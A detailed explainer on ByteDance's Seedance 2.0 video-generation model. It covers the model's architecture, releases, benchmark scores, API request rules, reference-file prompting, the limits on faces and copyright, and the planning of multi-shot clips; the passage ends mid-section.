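# Multi-shot storytelling and reference-video control in ByteDance's Seedance 2.0

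## What Seedance 2.0 is and how it makes video and sound

Seedance 2.0 is a generative video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and was released in China in February 2026. A user writes an instruction, called a prompt, and the model returns a clip, which is a video file of 4 to 15 seconds with speech, sound effects and music. A clip may be a single unbroken take or contain cuts. A shot is the stretch of video between two cuts, and a multi-shot clip is one with several shots.

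Users can also upload up to nine images, three videos and three audio files, according to *Seedance 2.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), the technical report by the company's AI research team. Each file is a reference, and users specify in the prompt what the model should take from it, such as a face, a voice, a camera movement or a style of painting. One sample prompt in ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) is for a 15-second film based on four images, one each for the shooting script, character, setting and props. The model can also edit or continue an uploaded video. ByteDance sorts these uses into text-to-video (a prompt alone), image-to-video (a prompt and a starting image) and reference-to-video (a prompt and references).

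### From noise to video

Seedance 2.0 belongs to a family of diffusion models. *Seedance 1.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes the first model in the family, whose design has been published in the most detail.

A diffusion model learns to generate video by learning to remove noise. Engineers mix random noise, which looks like television static, into real videos and train a neural network to predict how the noise changed them. After training at every noise level, the network can start from pure noise and turn it into a new video in small steps, using the prompt to guide each one.

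Seedance 1.0 uses a version of this called flow matching. Write *x* for a training video as a long list of numbers, *ε* for an equally long list of random numbers, and *t* for the noise level, between 0 and 1. In the standard form of the method, the damaged video is

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)·*x* + *t*·*ε*

The network receives *x*ₜ, *t* and a caption, and predicts the velocity *v* = *ε* − *x*, the direction from the clean video towards the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To generate a video, the program starts with pure noise at *t* = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity until *t* reaches 0. Long or high-resolution videos need more noise before their content disappears, so ByteDance's engineers shifted training on those videos towards higher noise levels.

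Working on raw pixels would take too much computation, so a separate network, the variational autoencoder, first compresses the video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in both height and width. It stores 48 numbers at each remaining position, compared with three for each original pixel, which reduces the total to 1/64 of the original (48 / (3 × 4 × 16 × 16)). A five-second clip of 121 frames at 864 by 480 pixels shrinks from about 150 million numbers to about 2.4 million, on a grid of 31 frames with 30 rows and 54 columns. Diffusion happens on this grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that OpenAI's first Sora model worked in broadly the same way.

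The network that removes the noise is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It treats each position on the grid as a token, and in each layer a token draws information from other tokens, an operation called attention. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles of OpenAI contrasts diffusion transformers with language models, which generate one token at a time based on the earlier ones. A typical video diffusion model processes the whole sequence at once, according to MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds*. The last second of a clip can therefore influence the first while both are still partly noise.

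Attention takes a lot of computation because the amount grows with the number of pairs of tokens. The example clip has about 50,000 tokens, which make about 2.5 billion pairs. Seedance 1.0 reduces this by using two types of layer. In spatial layers, a token attends only to its own frame and the words of the caption, which cuts the example to about 81 million pairs of visual tokens. In temporal layers, it attends across all frames, but only within a window of the picture. This base network makes video at 480p, and a second diffusion model, the refiner, enlarges it to 720p or 1080p and adds detail.

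ByteDance trained Seedance 1.0 on small still images first, then on clips of 3 to 12 seconds at 12 frames per second, then at higher resolution, and finally at 24 frames per second. It then fine-tuned the model on hand-picked videos and trained it against three reward models, which are networks that had learned from human preferences to score videos. One scored agreement with the text and the stability of shapes, one scored motion, and one scored the look of key frames. The last step was distillation, which trains the network to reach a similar result in far fewer steps. Together with other optimisations, distillation made generation about ten times faster, and a five-second 1080p clip took 41.4 seconds on an NVIDIA L20 processor.

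### Why cuts and recurring characters are hard

A transformer doesn't track the order of its tokens by default, so engineers attach a position code to each one. The usual code, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the token's numbers by angles that depend on its frame, row and column, which makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens. According to *Rethinking Position Embedding as a Context Controller* (2026), early video models applied these codes on the assumption that a clip is continuous. A cut breaks that assumption because the frames on either side of it are 1/24 of a second apart but may have nothing in common, while two close-ups of the same face may be ten seconds apart.

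A single caption for a whole clip also causes problems, because nothing ties each sentence to a particular shot. Rain meant for the second shot can appear in the first. EchoShot, a research model described in the same paper, puts a jump in the time code at each cut and links each shot to its own caption. In a related arrangement, Seedance 1.0's training sequences interleave visual and text tokens, with the shots in chronological order and a detailed caption for each. Its engineers also kept multi-shot training clips, up to 12 seconds long, so the network could learn from real cuts. Because users seldom write in the style of those captions, a language model first rewrites each prompt to match it.

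Recurring characters are harder to keep consistent, because nothing in the published design stores a character. "A woman in a red coat" fits any number of women, and only attention between the tokens of the first and third shots makes the woman the same in both. In Seedance 1.0, even this connection can be indirect. If the windows in the temporal layers stay fixed, information about a face on the left of one shot has to pass through a spatial layer before it can affect a face on the right of the next. Researchers now test for this problem with benchmarks such as *PersonaShot* (2026), which covers the continuity of people across shots.

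*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, points out that Seedance 2.0 generates its shots and cuts in a single pass instead of joining separate clips, which helps to keep characters and scenes consistent. This works only within a clip, because a second generation starts from fresh noise, and its only information about the character comes from the prompt and any references the user supplies.

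### How Seedance 1.5 pro makes picture and sound together

One way to add sound to a generated video is to have a second model create the audio after the picture is finished. The second model can time the sound of a footstep to a foot landing, but it cannot change lip movements to fit the speech. Joint generation creates picture and sound together, so each can adapt to the other. ByteDance introduced this method to the series with *Seedance 1.5 pro* (ByteDance Seed, 2025).

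1. Engineers select training videos with attention to how well sound and picture fit together and how expressive the motion is. A captioning system describes what can be heard as well as what can be seen. The training follows a curriculum, meaning that the mix of data changes on a schedule.
2. The network itself is a diffusion transformer with two branches, for picture and for sound. Both streams start as noise.
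3. A cross-modal joint module connects the branches. While the model removes noise, the emerging speech can influence the emerging lips, and the lips the speech. The design builds on MMDiT, an architecture that Seedance 1.0 already used for words and pictures: each type of token has its own weights, but the types meet in a shared attention operation.
4. ByteDance trains the network on several tasks at once: video with sound from a text, video with sound from an image and a text, and the silent version of each.
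5. Fine-tuning on high-quality audiovisual material comes next, and then training against reward models that score motion, visual aesthetics and the fidelity of the sound.
6. Distillation cuts the number of denoising steps. Together with lower-precision arithmetic and parallel processing, it makes generation more than ten times faster.

The account is much less detailed than the one for Seedance 1.0. ByteDance gives no size for either branch and does not explain how the model encodes sound. The report also has no experiment that removes the joint module and measures the drop in performance, so its evidence for the design is how well the finished model performs. ByteDance's evaluators preferred 1.5 pro to Google's Veo 3.1 and Kuaishou's Kling 2.6 for matching lips to speech, and found the emotional expression in OpenAI's Sora 2 particularly vivid.

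### What ByteDance has disclosed about Seedance 2.0

Even less detail is available about Seedance 2.0. ByteDance describes a "unified multimodal audio-video joint generation architecture" that takes text, images, audio and video as input. The company says it has moved from synchronised generation of sound and picture in 1.5 to a single multimodal framework, but does not say whether that framework keeps the two branches.

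The launch announcement also credits "the efficiency of a sparse architecture". In machine learning, "sparse" commonly means either that a network activates only some of its parts for a given input or that its attention skips most pairs of tokens. ByteDance has not specified which it means. Seedance 1.0 used sparse attention to speed up generation, but this is only weak evidence for the second meaning because Seedance 2.0 is a new and larger model.

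*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed, along with everything about the architecture except that one adjective. The technical report goes straight from its introduction to its evaluation.

ByteDance has not said how Seedance 2.0 processes references, and this is the gap that matters most to users. Seedance 1.0 attaches a clean starting image to the noisy input and uses a mask to mark it as a frame to keep. This works because a first frame has a fixed place in the clip, which a reference photograph of an actor does not. *Rethinking Position Embedding as a Context Controller* describes two solutions published by other teams. HunyuanCustom and Stand-In give the tokens of a reference image invented positions, at negative times or outside the borders of the picture, where attention can reach them without confusing them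 with frames of the clip. Seedance 2.0 may do something similar, but without details from ByteDance, tests are the only guide to which parts of a reference the model will use.

### Release history

ByteDance published Seedance 1.0 in June 2025. It made silent video from text or an image and could already produce several shots in one clip. On 10 June it led both video rankings on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models by public vote. Seedance 1.5 pro added sound in December 2025.

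ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in stages. Asia Society's *China 5* dates the release to Saturday, 7 February 2026, while Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance launch of next-gen AI video model boosts Chinese tech stocks*, says a pre-release version came out on the Sunday. The earlier date fits better, because PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026) reproduces a 7 February post from a user who had already made a 15-second martial-arts clip with the model. Trivium China's *ByteDance's seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026) describes this first release as a quiet one to a limited group, and PetaPixel says the group was on Jimeng, ByteDance's platform for AI images and video. ByteDance officially announced the launch on 12 February.

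By April, developers could connect their own software to the model through an API on Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service. The model's identifier there ends in 260128, which looks like a build date of 28 January. Around the same time, ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor, CapCut, for paying users in several regions, including the United States, Japan and parts of Europe.

On 31 July 2026 ByteDance launched a newer version, Seedance 2.5, which builds on the 2.0 architecture. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), Seedance 2.5 generates up to 30 seconds in one pass, accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files, and lets users edit part of a clip by specifying timestamps. ByteDance concedes that complex motion and interaction between several subjects still need work. TMTPost's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* ("Seedance 2.5 is here: can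 ByteDance beat itself?"), a hands-on test two days after the launch, found that the new model's videos were longer and steadier, but their details still fell short.

Two offshoots of Seedance 2.5 followed in the autumn. In October, ByteDance offered a 4K version to 20 studios and directors (EconoTimes, *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K*, 2026). On 2 December, it launched Seedance Space, which makes 180-degree 3D video for a headset (Lignel, *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset*, 2026).

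Seedance 3.0 may come out in late December 2026. The date comes from a 30 November social media post by the filmmaker Junie Lau, which TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) reports, citing Chinese media. ByteDance has not announced a schedule or any features.

### How to read the SeedVideoBench 2.0 scores

Most of the published measurements of Seedance 2.0 come from SeedVideoBench 2.0, a test set and rating procedure that ByteDance developed with experts from the media industry. Automated programs measure the more objective qualities, such as motion stability. For subjective qualities such as aesthetics, experts review the clips without knowing which model made them. Evaluators from advertising and game production judge narrative and visual quality. ByteDance does not say for each score whether it came from people or programs. It also chose the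 prompts, criteria and raters for a comparison that included its own model.

The scores use two different scales.

| Score | Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Motion quality | 1–5 | Whether movement is stable, physically plausible and lively |
| Prompt following, text-to-video and image-to-video | 1–5 | Whether picture and sound match the prompt, with a separate score for each |
| Aesthetics | 1–5 | Lighting, framing, colour and design |
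| Audio quality; audio-visual sync | 1–5 | How good the sound is; how well it fits the picture in time |
| Image preservation | 1–5 | How faithfully the clip keeps the starting image |
| Reference alignment | 1–5 | How closely the output matches the reference |
| Editing consistency | 1–5 | How well the parts outside an edit survive it |
| Task following | 1–3 | Whether the model did the kind of task asked with the references |
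| Prompt following, reference-to-video | 1–3 | Whether the output matches the prompt |

The same score therefore means different things in different columns. A 2.5 is three quarters of the way up the scale for task following but well below the middle of the scale for reference alignment. The previous edition, SeedVideoBench 1.5, used a five-point scale from 1 ("Extremely Dissatisfied") to 5 ("Extremely Satisfied").

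For text-to-video and image-to-video, ByteDance also publishes the share of clips that reach a given mark. The usability rate is the share with at least 3 out of 5, and the satisfaction rate the share with at least 4. For text-to-video there is a delight rate as well, the share with a full 5. When raters give whole marks, these shares determine the mean:

mean = 1 + share(≥2) + share(≥3) + share(≥4) + share(5)

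For motion in text-to-video, 97.55% of Seedance 2.0's clips were usable, 67.18% were satisfactory and 10.43% were delightful. If every clip scored at least 2, the mean is 1 + 1 + 0.9755 + 0.6718 + 0.1043, or 3.75, which matches ByteDance's published figure. About a third of the clips scored below 4. The rates are often more useful than the mean for deciding how many attempts to pay for.

At least one published score is below the scale's stated minimum of 1. Kling 2.6 scored 0.56 for following instructions about animal sounds. Either raters could give a zero, perhaps for a missing sound, or the figure is a mistake.

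The rival models in these comparisons are Kuaishou Technology's Kling, Google DeepMind's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, ShengShu Technology's Vidu and Alibaba's Wan. The selection varies by task because few of them accept the same range of references as Seedance 2.0. In the reference-to-video results, "Kling 3.0" and "Kling 3 Omni" appear to be the same model, since ByteDance cites the same source for both names. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue the Sora app and API.

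## Preparing a request: input files, their roles and refused uploads

A request to Seedance 2.0 consists of a prompt, any reference files and a few settings, such as clip length. Users fill in a form in an app or send the same information from their own software through the API. The model is available in ByteDance's own apps and in Firefly, Adobe's app for AI images and video. Developers can also reach the API through resellers, which pass customers' requests on to ByteDance. The resellers publish detailed rules but disagree on some of them.

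### Choosing a mode

The user first chooses between text only, first and last frame, and references.

A text-only prompt suits scenes where no one has to look like a particular person. One of ByteDance's sample prompts describes a pair of figure skaters. The man loses his axis in a spin, the woman steadies him with a look, and they finish with a synchronised jump. The prompt specifies the costumes and the order of events and leaves the faces and the rink to the model.

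In first-frame mode, the clip starts from an uploaded image. In another of ByteDance's samples, a figure in a painting leans out of the picture frame, takes a sip of cola and hurriedly puts it back when footsteps approach. The painting has to be on screen from the start for the joke to work. A user can add a second image as the last frame, and the model generates the movement between the two. A user can also start a clip where an earlier one ended by uploading the earlier clip's last frame as the new first frame. The API returns that last frame as an image on request, according to APIYI's *Seedance 2.0 Video Generation API Reference*.

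Reference mode accepts images, videos and audio files together, and none of them has a fixed place in the clip. For example, a photograph of a product can determine how the product looks in a shot from another angle or in another room. This is the mode for copying camera work, using a piece of music, or editing or extending an existing video.

The names of the modes vary. WaveSpeedAI's *Seedance 2.0 Complete Guide* lists a "First/Last Frame Mode" and a "Universal Reference Mode". Firefly users choose between two tabs, Frames and Media, according to Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026).

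The API has no separate switch for the mode. Instead, each file carries a role, and the roles determine the mode:

| Mode | Files | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | None |
| First frame | 1 image | `first_frame`, or no role |
| First and last frame | 2 images | `first_frame` and `last_frame` |
| References | Up to 9 images, 3 videos and 3 audio files | `reference_image`, `reference_video`, `reference_audio` |

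A single image without a role counts as a first frame, so a developer who sends a picture of a character and forgets to set its role will get a clip that opens on that picture.

### Why the API separates first frames from references

A request to the API cannot combine a first frame with references. The resellers APIYI and amux both say that a task can use only one image mode. A user who marks a photograph as the first frame therefore can't add a reference video for the camera work or a song for the soundtrack. Some apps let users upload the extra files anyway. One app, which sends its requests through BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud service outside China, ignores videos, audio and additional images in its strict frame mode, according to its documentation, *Seedance 2.0*.

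The reason is probably technical. If Seedance 2.0 still uses a mask for first frames, as Seedance 1.0 did, the two kinds of image enter the network by different routes, and ByteDance may not have trained the model on requests that use both. The rule also avoids some contradictions, because a first frame already fixes the subject, lighting and camera position, and a reference could show different ones.

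Users can get around the separation by asking for a first frame in the prompt. EvoLink's *Seedance 2.0 Reference-to-Video* lists this among the typical uses of a reference image, with the prompt specifying which image comes first or last. The image is still a reference, and only the prompt ties it to the start of the clip. First-frame mode is safer when the opening has to match a picture closely, for example one of a package with small lettering, and the user can add music afterwards in an editing program. Reference mode makes more sense when the clip has to take its movement from a video or its rhythm from a song.

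### Uploading the files

Firefly and most of the resellers accept up to nine images, three videos and three audio files. They differ mainly in the total number of files allowed. Firefly and WaveSpeedAI both set a limit of 12 per request, so nine images and three videos leave no room for audio. APIYI and EvoLink list the separate limits without a total, which would permit 15 files. fal, a company that hosts AI models for developers, also sets a limit of 12, so the lower total isn't unique to apps.

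The rules for individual files are stricter than the numbers suggest:

| File | Formats | Limits | Differences between providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | JPEG, PNG, WebP | 300 to 6,000 pixels per side; width 0.4 to 2.5 times the height; 30 MB each | APIYI also lists BMP, TIFF, GIF, HEIC and HEIF |
| Video | MP4, MOV | 2 to 15 seconds each and 15 seconds in total; 24 to 60 frames per second | EvoLink accepts up to 1080p and 50 MB per file; fal accepts up to 720p and 50 MB for all files together |
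| Audio | MP3, WAV | 2 to 15 seconds each and 15 seconds in total; 15 MB each | amux allows audio on its own; APIYI, EvoLink and fal require an image or a video with it |

Users will run into the 15-second total limit most often. Three reference videos can average only five seconds each, so a user should trim each one to the movement that matters. Video straight from a phone may also be too large. EvoLink allows up to 2,086,876 pixels per frame, just above the 2,073,600 in a standard 1080p frame. A 4K recording has about four times as many, so the user has to shrink it first.

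Developers usually send a web address for each file, and the provider fetches the file. Some providers also accept Base64, which writes a file as text inside the request and makes the file about a third larger. EvoLink limits the whole request to 64 MB and tells users not to use Base64, while APIYI accepts it for images.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also passes requests on to the model, has tighter limits. The introduction to its page *Seedance 2.0* repeats ByteDance's figures, but the parameter list allows only four reference images and one reference video. Clips can last at most 12 seconds instead of 15, and reference images don't work at 1080p. Developers should therefore check their own provider's parameter list rather than rely on the introduction.

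Seedance 2.5 is much less restrictive. According to fal, it accepts up to 50 files in total and up to 30.2 seconds of reference video combined.

### Giving each file a job

When a user uploads a file, the prompt has to name the file and specify what the model should take from it. A ten-second video of a dancer, for example, contains a person, a costume, a room, a dance and a camera movement, and the user may want only one of these.

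When a user uploads files to Firefly, the app names them by type and numbers each type separately, so the first image becomes Image1, the second Image2 and the first video Video1. The user refers to a file in the prompt by typing @ followed by its name, as in Adobe's example, "@Image1 is a person holding the object in @Image2."

The API numbers files in the order they appear in the request. EvoLink recommends explicit labels such as @image1 and says only that plain wording such as "image 1" "may still be understood". LaoZhang API, another reseller, uses the plain wording throughout. Because the spelling varies between services, it is safest to copy the form that the service shows on screen.

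An image can also carry instructions of its own, as when a user uploads a storyboard and asks the model to follow it.

Providers give different limits for prompt length. APIYI allows about 1,000 English words, EvoLink recommends no more than 500 characters for prompts in Chinese, and Cloudflare allows up to 2,000 characters. A user explaining 12 files within Cloudflare's limit would have fewer than 170 characters for each, if Cloudflare accepted that many files.

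### Setting length, shape and sound

The length is a whole number of seconds from 4 to 15. APIYI and EvoLink default to five seconds. On APIYI, a value of −1 lets the model choose the length, and fal's "auto" setting does the same. This is convenient for experiments but awkward for an advertisement with a fixed slot, and the user pays for whatever length the model chooses.

The usual aspect ratios are 16:9, 4:3, 1:1, 3:4, 9:16 (vertical phone video) and 21:9 (widescreen cinema). An adaptive setting chooses the ratio based on the input. APIYI recommends this setting for first frames because a fixed ratio can make the program crop the image. Firefly users can crop the image themselves before generating the clip.

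Sound is on by default at APIYI, EvoLink and fal, so developers who want a silent clip must turn it off. In Firefly, users turn it on with a toggle. ByteDance advertises two-channel stereo, but APIYI describes the sound from its API as mono. Anyone who needs stereo can check a short test clip before ordering a long series.

Some services also let users enter a seed, a number that controls the random choices at the start of generation. Reusing the seed with the same request gives a similar clip but not an identical one. Users can keep the seed and change one phrase in a prompt to see roughly what that phrase does.

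The API can add a visible watermark in the bottom-right corner that labels the clip as AI-generated. APIYI and Cloudflare both leave it off by default, and LaoZhang API describes "off" as the common setting. The last frame that APIYI returns for use in a following clip never has the watermark, so the mark doesn't carry over into that clip.

After the user submits the request, an app shows the clip when it is ready. The API instead returns a task ID, which the developer's program uses to check at intervals whether the clip is finished. The program then has to save the file within 24 hours, before the download link expires at both APIYI and EvoLink.

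### A worked example: the fruit-tea advertisement

LaoZhang API's documentation includes a complete request for an apple fruit tea advertisement in first-person view. The request uses two images, one video and one audio file, all stored on ByteDance's servers.

1. **Mode.** The advertisement needs a video for the camera and a file for the music, so it has to use reference mode.
2. **Files.** The developer lists the opening image first and the closing image second, followed by the video and the audio file. Both images have the role `reference_image`, even though one will open the clip and the other will close it.
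3. **Prompt.** Each file gets a job in the prompt, as the table below shows.
4. **Settings.** The clip lasts 11 seconds and has a 16:9 picture, with sound on and the watermark off.

| Words in the prompt | File | What the model should take from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Use the first-person camera composition from video 1 throughout" | The video | The viewpoint and framing, for the whole clip |
| "use audio 1 as background music" | The audio file | The music |
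| "The first frame is image 1" | The first image | The opening picture |
| "freeze the final frame as image 2" | The second image | The closing picture, held still |

Another phrase in the prompt specifies a first-person advertisement for apple fruit tea. It gives the clip's subject and doesn't refer to any file.

The wording for the video is the most careful, specifying only its "camera composition". If the video showed somebody making coffee, the prompt would still call for tea. Without the word "throughout", the model could open with the first-person view and then cut to a view of the person from outside.

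The prompt is much vaguer about the action. It fixes the beginning and the end of the advertisement but never describes what happens in between. A version with labels could fill the gap:

> Film the whole clip from the first-person viewpoint of @Video1. Open on @Image1. Two hands slice an apple, drop the pieces into a cup and pour in the tea. Play @Audio1 as background music. End on @Image2 and hold it still.

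LaoZhang API also gives a text-only request for the same product. The prompt asks for a first-person view, fast editing and a fresh, bright style, but supplies no opening picture, tune or closing picture for the model to match. This would be enough to try out the idea, though a company that has to show its own cup and use its own music needs the version with references.

### When a file has no job, or two files have the same one

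The easiest mistake is to upload the images in the wrong order. If the closing picture comes first in the fruit-tea request, it becomes image 1. The request is still valid, but the unchanged prompt now specifies that picture as the opening of the advertisement.

The failure is less predictable when the prompt doesn't specify how to use a file. Suppose the user deletes the words about the final frame but leaves the second image in the request. The role `reference_image` still identifies it as a reference, but the prompt no longer specifies its purpose. If the image shows the finished drink, the model could include the drink halfway through or in every shot, copy only the picture's colours, or ignore the image, and the result may differ between attempts. The prompt "make an advertisement using @Video1" has the same weakness because it names the file but not the part to use.

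Two files conflict when the prompt gives them the same role. If a second video showed the preparation from a fixed camera across the table, a prompt asking for the camera work of both videos would call for two incompatible viewpoints. The model might follow one, switch between them or produce an awkward mixture. The user can avoid this by using the first-person view for the preparation and the fixed camera for the finished drink, or by taking the viewpoint from one video and the hand movements from the other.

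A prompt can also contradict a reference file, for example by mentioning a red cup when the image shows a green one. It is better to leave the colour out of the prompt when the image already shows it.

EvoLink's published order of priority for its adaptive aspect ratio setting is the reference video, then the images, then the prompt. A landscape video used only for its camera movement could therefore make the clip landscape, even if the product photographs are vertical. Setting the ratio manually avoids this.

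The API's error messages are little help with any of these mistakes. The errors that APIYI lists concern invalid settings, access, usage limits, moderation and server faults. A prompt with muddled assignments can pass all these checks and produce a clip that the user has to pay for, whereas APIYI doesn't charge for rejected requests. Luma AI's *Seedance 2.0 Basics* advises users to assign each input clearly for more control over the output. This advice fits the way the prompts work, but it comes from a company that offers the model and isn't a measured result. SeedVideoBench 2.0 has no separate score for requests with missing or competing assignments.

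### Real people

The filters can refuse a file even when its format and role are correct. Ordinary users will probably run into this most often with photographs of real people. ByteDance requires identity verification or prior legal authorisation before anyone uses a real portrait as a subject reference (a reference for how a person looks or sounds). The rule is meant to stop people from putting others into videos without their consent. That risk became obvious in the first days after the release, when a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread online.

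Services apply the rule differently. Firefly blocks any reference image or video in which it detects a real human face, and notifies the user. Adobe offers no verification procedure for Seedance and suggests describing the person in the prompt or choosing another model instead. APIYI also rejects uploads with real faces.

BytePlus has a library for material showing real people who have given permission. According to YingTu, a site with guides to AI tools, the process involves the actor's authorisation, verification and an upload of the material, which then receives an asset ID. The developer puts this ID in the request in place of an ordinary file. This is more work than uploading a photograph, but it links the actor's face to a record of consent.

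A simple face filter has no such record, so it can detect a face but not whether the person agreed to the picture's use. As a result, it also blocks users who upload pictures of themselves. AI-generated faces are also a problem because a realistic one may look just like a photograph. EvoLink now accepts realistic AI-generated people, so the same picture may be accepted by one service and refused by another.

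In February 2026, ByteDance suspended a feature that generated a person's voice from a photograph of their face. The feature could have let a stranger make someone appear to speak in their own voice without a recording of it, and photographs of most people are far easier to find than recordings. Users can still upload an audio file as a voice reference.

### Copyrighted characters and the dispute with the studios

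ByteDance also restricts the use of copyrighted characters. Users will find these rules harder to apply than the rules on faces, which a filter can detect, because permission to use a character depends on who owns it and what they have licensed. APIYI's error code for moderation refusals covers both real faces and "policy violations", so users may not be able to tell from the code alone what was wrong with a picture.

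Clips that people made immediately after the release turned the restrictions into a public issue. They included the fight between Cruise and Pitt and the characters from *Friends* as otters. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of large-scale copyright infringement. On 13 February 2026, Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the company had trained the model on Disney's works without paying for them. Paramount Skydance had sent its own letter by 15 February, naming *Star Trek*, *South Park* and *Dora the Explorer* among the works affected.

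Of these complaints, Disney's allegation is about training, which took place before any user wrote a prompt. A filter on uploads and prompts can block new clips of Disney characters, but it cannot change what the model was trained on.

ByteDance responded on 16 February that it respected intellectual property rights and had heard the concerns, and it promised stronger safeguards. The MPA still sent its own cease-and-desist letter that month, and on 16 March two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, demanding that he shut Seedance down.

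On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*, presents it as a commitment by ByteDance to restrain its models. The memorandum covers Seedance and the company's image generator, Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Two days later, TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported that ByteDance had added new safeguards to the Seedance platform.

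The agreement is a framework for cooperation. 钟 (2026), in *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成谅解备忘录* ("Motion Picture Association and ByteDance reach a memorandum of understanding"), writes that the measures will deal with infringement in both training and generation and should clarify how to license film material. The article lists the scope of licences, how the agreement will be monitored and how disputes will be handled as open questions. The memorandum does not in itself permit users to put a studio's characters in their clips.

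## Making several shots in one clip

The prompt has to describe what happens in the clip. A user can leave the cuts to the model, write a list of shots, or upload a storyboard, which is a sheet with one picture for each shot.

### Leaving the cuts to the model

Seedance 2.0 can divide a story into shots without instructions. One of ByteDance's sample prompts describes two dancers performing a Charleston in a 1920s jazz club, with a moving camera and some close-ups of their feet. The prompt doesn't specify the number or timing of the close-ups, which leaves both to the model.

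This method is the quickest and works well for trying out an idea. The model may also choose a shot that the user hadn't thought of. *PersonaShot* tested how well models turn one overall prompt into a coherent sequence of shots. Seedance scored 0.865 out of 1, ahead of two open-source systems, LTX-2.3 (0.624) and VGoT (0.535). The results don't include a version number for Seedance, but the paper cites ByteDance's report on Seedance 2.0.

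The user has little control over the sequence. Running the same prompt again can produce different shots, which is a problem for anyone who has to match a voice-over or an approved script.

### Writing a shot list

A shot list gives each shot's length, camera distance, camera movement and action, in order. It takes longer to write, but the user can check the clip against it line by line.

Describing each shot separately seems to help a little. *PersonaShot* ran Seedance on the same 1,000 samples both with one overall prompt and with a separate description for each shot. The separate descriptions raised the total score from 0.766 to 0.793. All 15 individual measures went up, none by more than 0.04.

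Timings are optional, and none of the prompts in ByteDance's launch announcement gives times for individual shots. The sword-fight prompt, for example, gives only the order of events. The camera moves in slowly between two fighters in the rain, a fast side view follows their feet as they charge, and the picture switches to slow motion when the blades meet. An ordered list suits action whose exact length doesn't matter, while timings make sense when a cut has to fall at a certain moment, such as on a beat of music or a word of narration.

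### Uploading a storyboard

A storyboard can show things that are hard to describe, such as where each person stands in the frame or how much space to leave for a slogan. It is also convenient for advertising and film teams that have already drawn one for a client.

The prompt for the four-image film in ByteDance's launch announcement assigns the files as follows:

| File | What the model should take from it |
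|---|---|
| @Image 1 | The shooting script, including the storyboard, shot sizes, camera movement, visuals and wording |
| @Image 2 | The character |
| @Image 3 | The scene |
| @Image 4 | The props |

The prompt doesn't describe a single shot, because the whole plan is in the first image.

A small pencil sketch can place a woman on the left of the frame, but the other three images supply details it can't show, such as her face and the pattern on her cup. The prompt should also specify the visual style of the finished clip, because otherwise the model could copy the pencil lines or show the sheet itself.

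A storyboard is a reference, so this method requires reference mode and rules out a strict first frame. There is also less evidence that it works than there is for a written script. *Seedance 2.0* lists subjects, motion, effects, style and editing among its reference tasks, but not storyboards, and the main evidence for the method is ByteDance's own demonstration.

### A 15-second story in five shots

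The following plan is an illustration, not a record of a test. In it, a woman brings a silent music box to a repairman, who gets it to play again. The last column estimates how long each action would take a real person. A user can time the actions by performing them.

| Shot | Seconds | Shot size | Camera | Action | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 | Wide | Still | The woman opens the door, walks to the counter and puts down the box | 4 s |
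| 2 | 3–5 | Medium | Still | The repairman looks from her to the box | 1.5 s |
| 3 | 5–9 | Close-up | Slow move in | His hands turn the key three times and lift the lid | 3 s |
| 4 | 9–12 | Close-up | Still | The woman listens, then smiles | 2.5 s |
| 5 | 12–15 | Medium, both people | Slow move back | He says, "It only needed winding" | 2 s |

Shot 1 is too short for its actions, even though the plan's actions take 13 seconds in total and appear to fit. Opening the door takes about a second, walking to the counter two, and putting down the box one more. The model would have to rush her, skip the door or take time from the next shot.

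The simplest solution is to start with the woman already at the counter. Putting down the box then takes one second, which leaves viewers two more to take in the room. Shot 3 could be a second shorter instead, but that would leave no spare time for turning the key, the action viewers most need to see.

Speech needs the same check. At about two and a half words per second, the repairman's four words take 1.6 seconds. A line of ten words would take four seconds and run past the end of the clip.

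The corrected plan makes a prompt of about 130 words:

> A small repair shop at dusk, warm lamplight. A woman in a yellow raincoat stands left of the counter, facing right. An old repairman in a grey apron stands right of it, facing left. The camera stays on the same side of the pair throughout. Five shots with hard cuts.
>
> 0–3 s: Wide shot, still camera. She puts a music box on the counter.
>
> 3–5 s: Medium shot of the repairman, still camera. He looks from her to the box.
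>
> 5–9 s: Close-up of his hands, slow move in. He turns the key three times and lifts the lid. A tune starts.
>
> 9–12 s: Close-up of her face, still camera. She listens, then smiles.
>
> 12–15 s: Medium shot of both, slow move back. He says, "It only needed winding."

The opening paragraph contains everything that applies to the whole clip, so the shot descriptions don't have to repeat it. Each shot has one camera instruction and at most two actions. The user could instead draw a five-panel storyboard, write the timings under the panels and upload it with pictures of the two characters and the box.

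### Good-looking cuts and requested cuts

ByteDance's scores suggest that Seedance 2.0 is better at making an attractive multi-shot clip than at making the one the user asked for. *Seedance 2.0* breaks its results down by type of prompt, and several of the types concern scripts or cuts. All these scores are out of 5:

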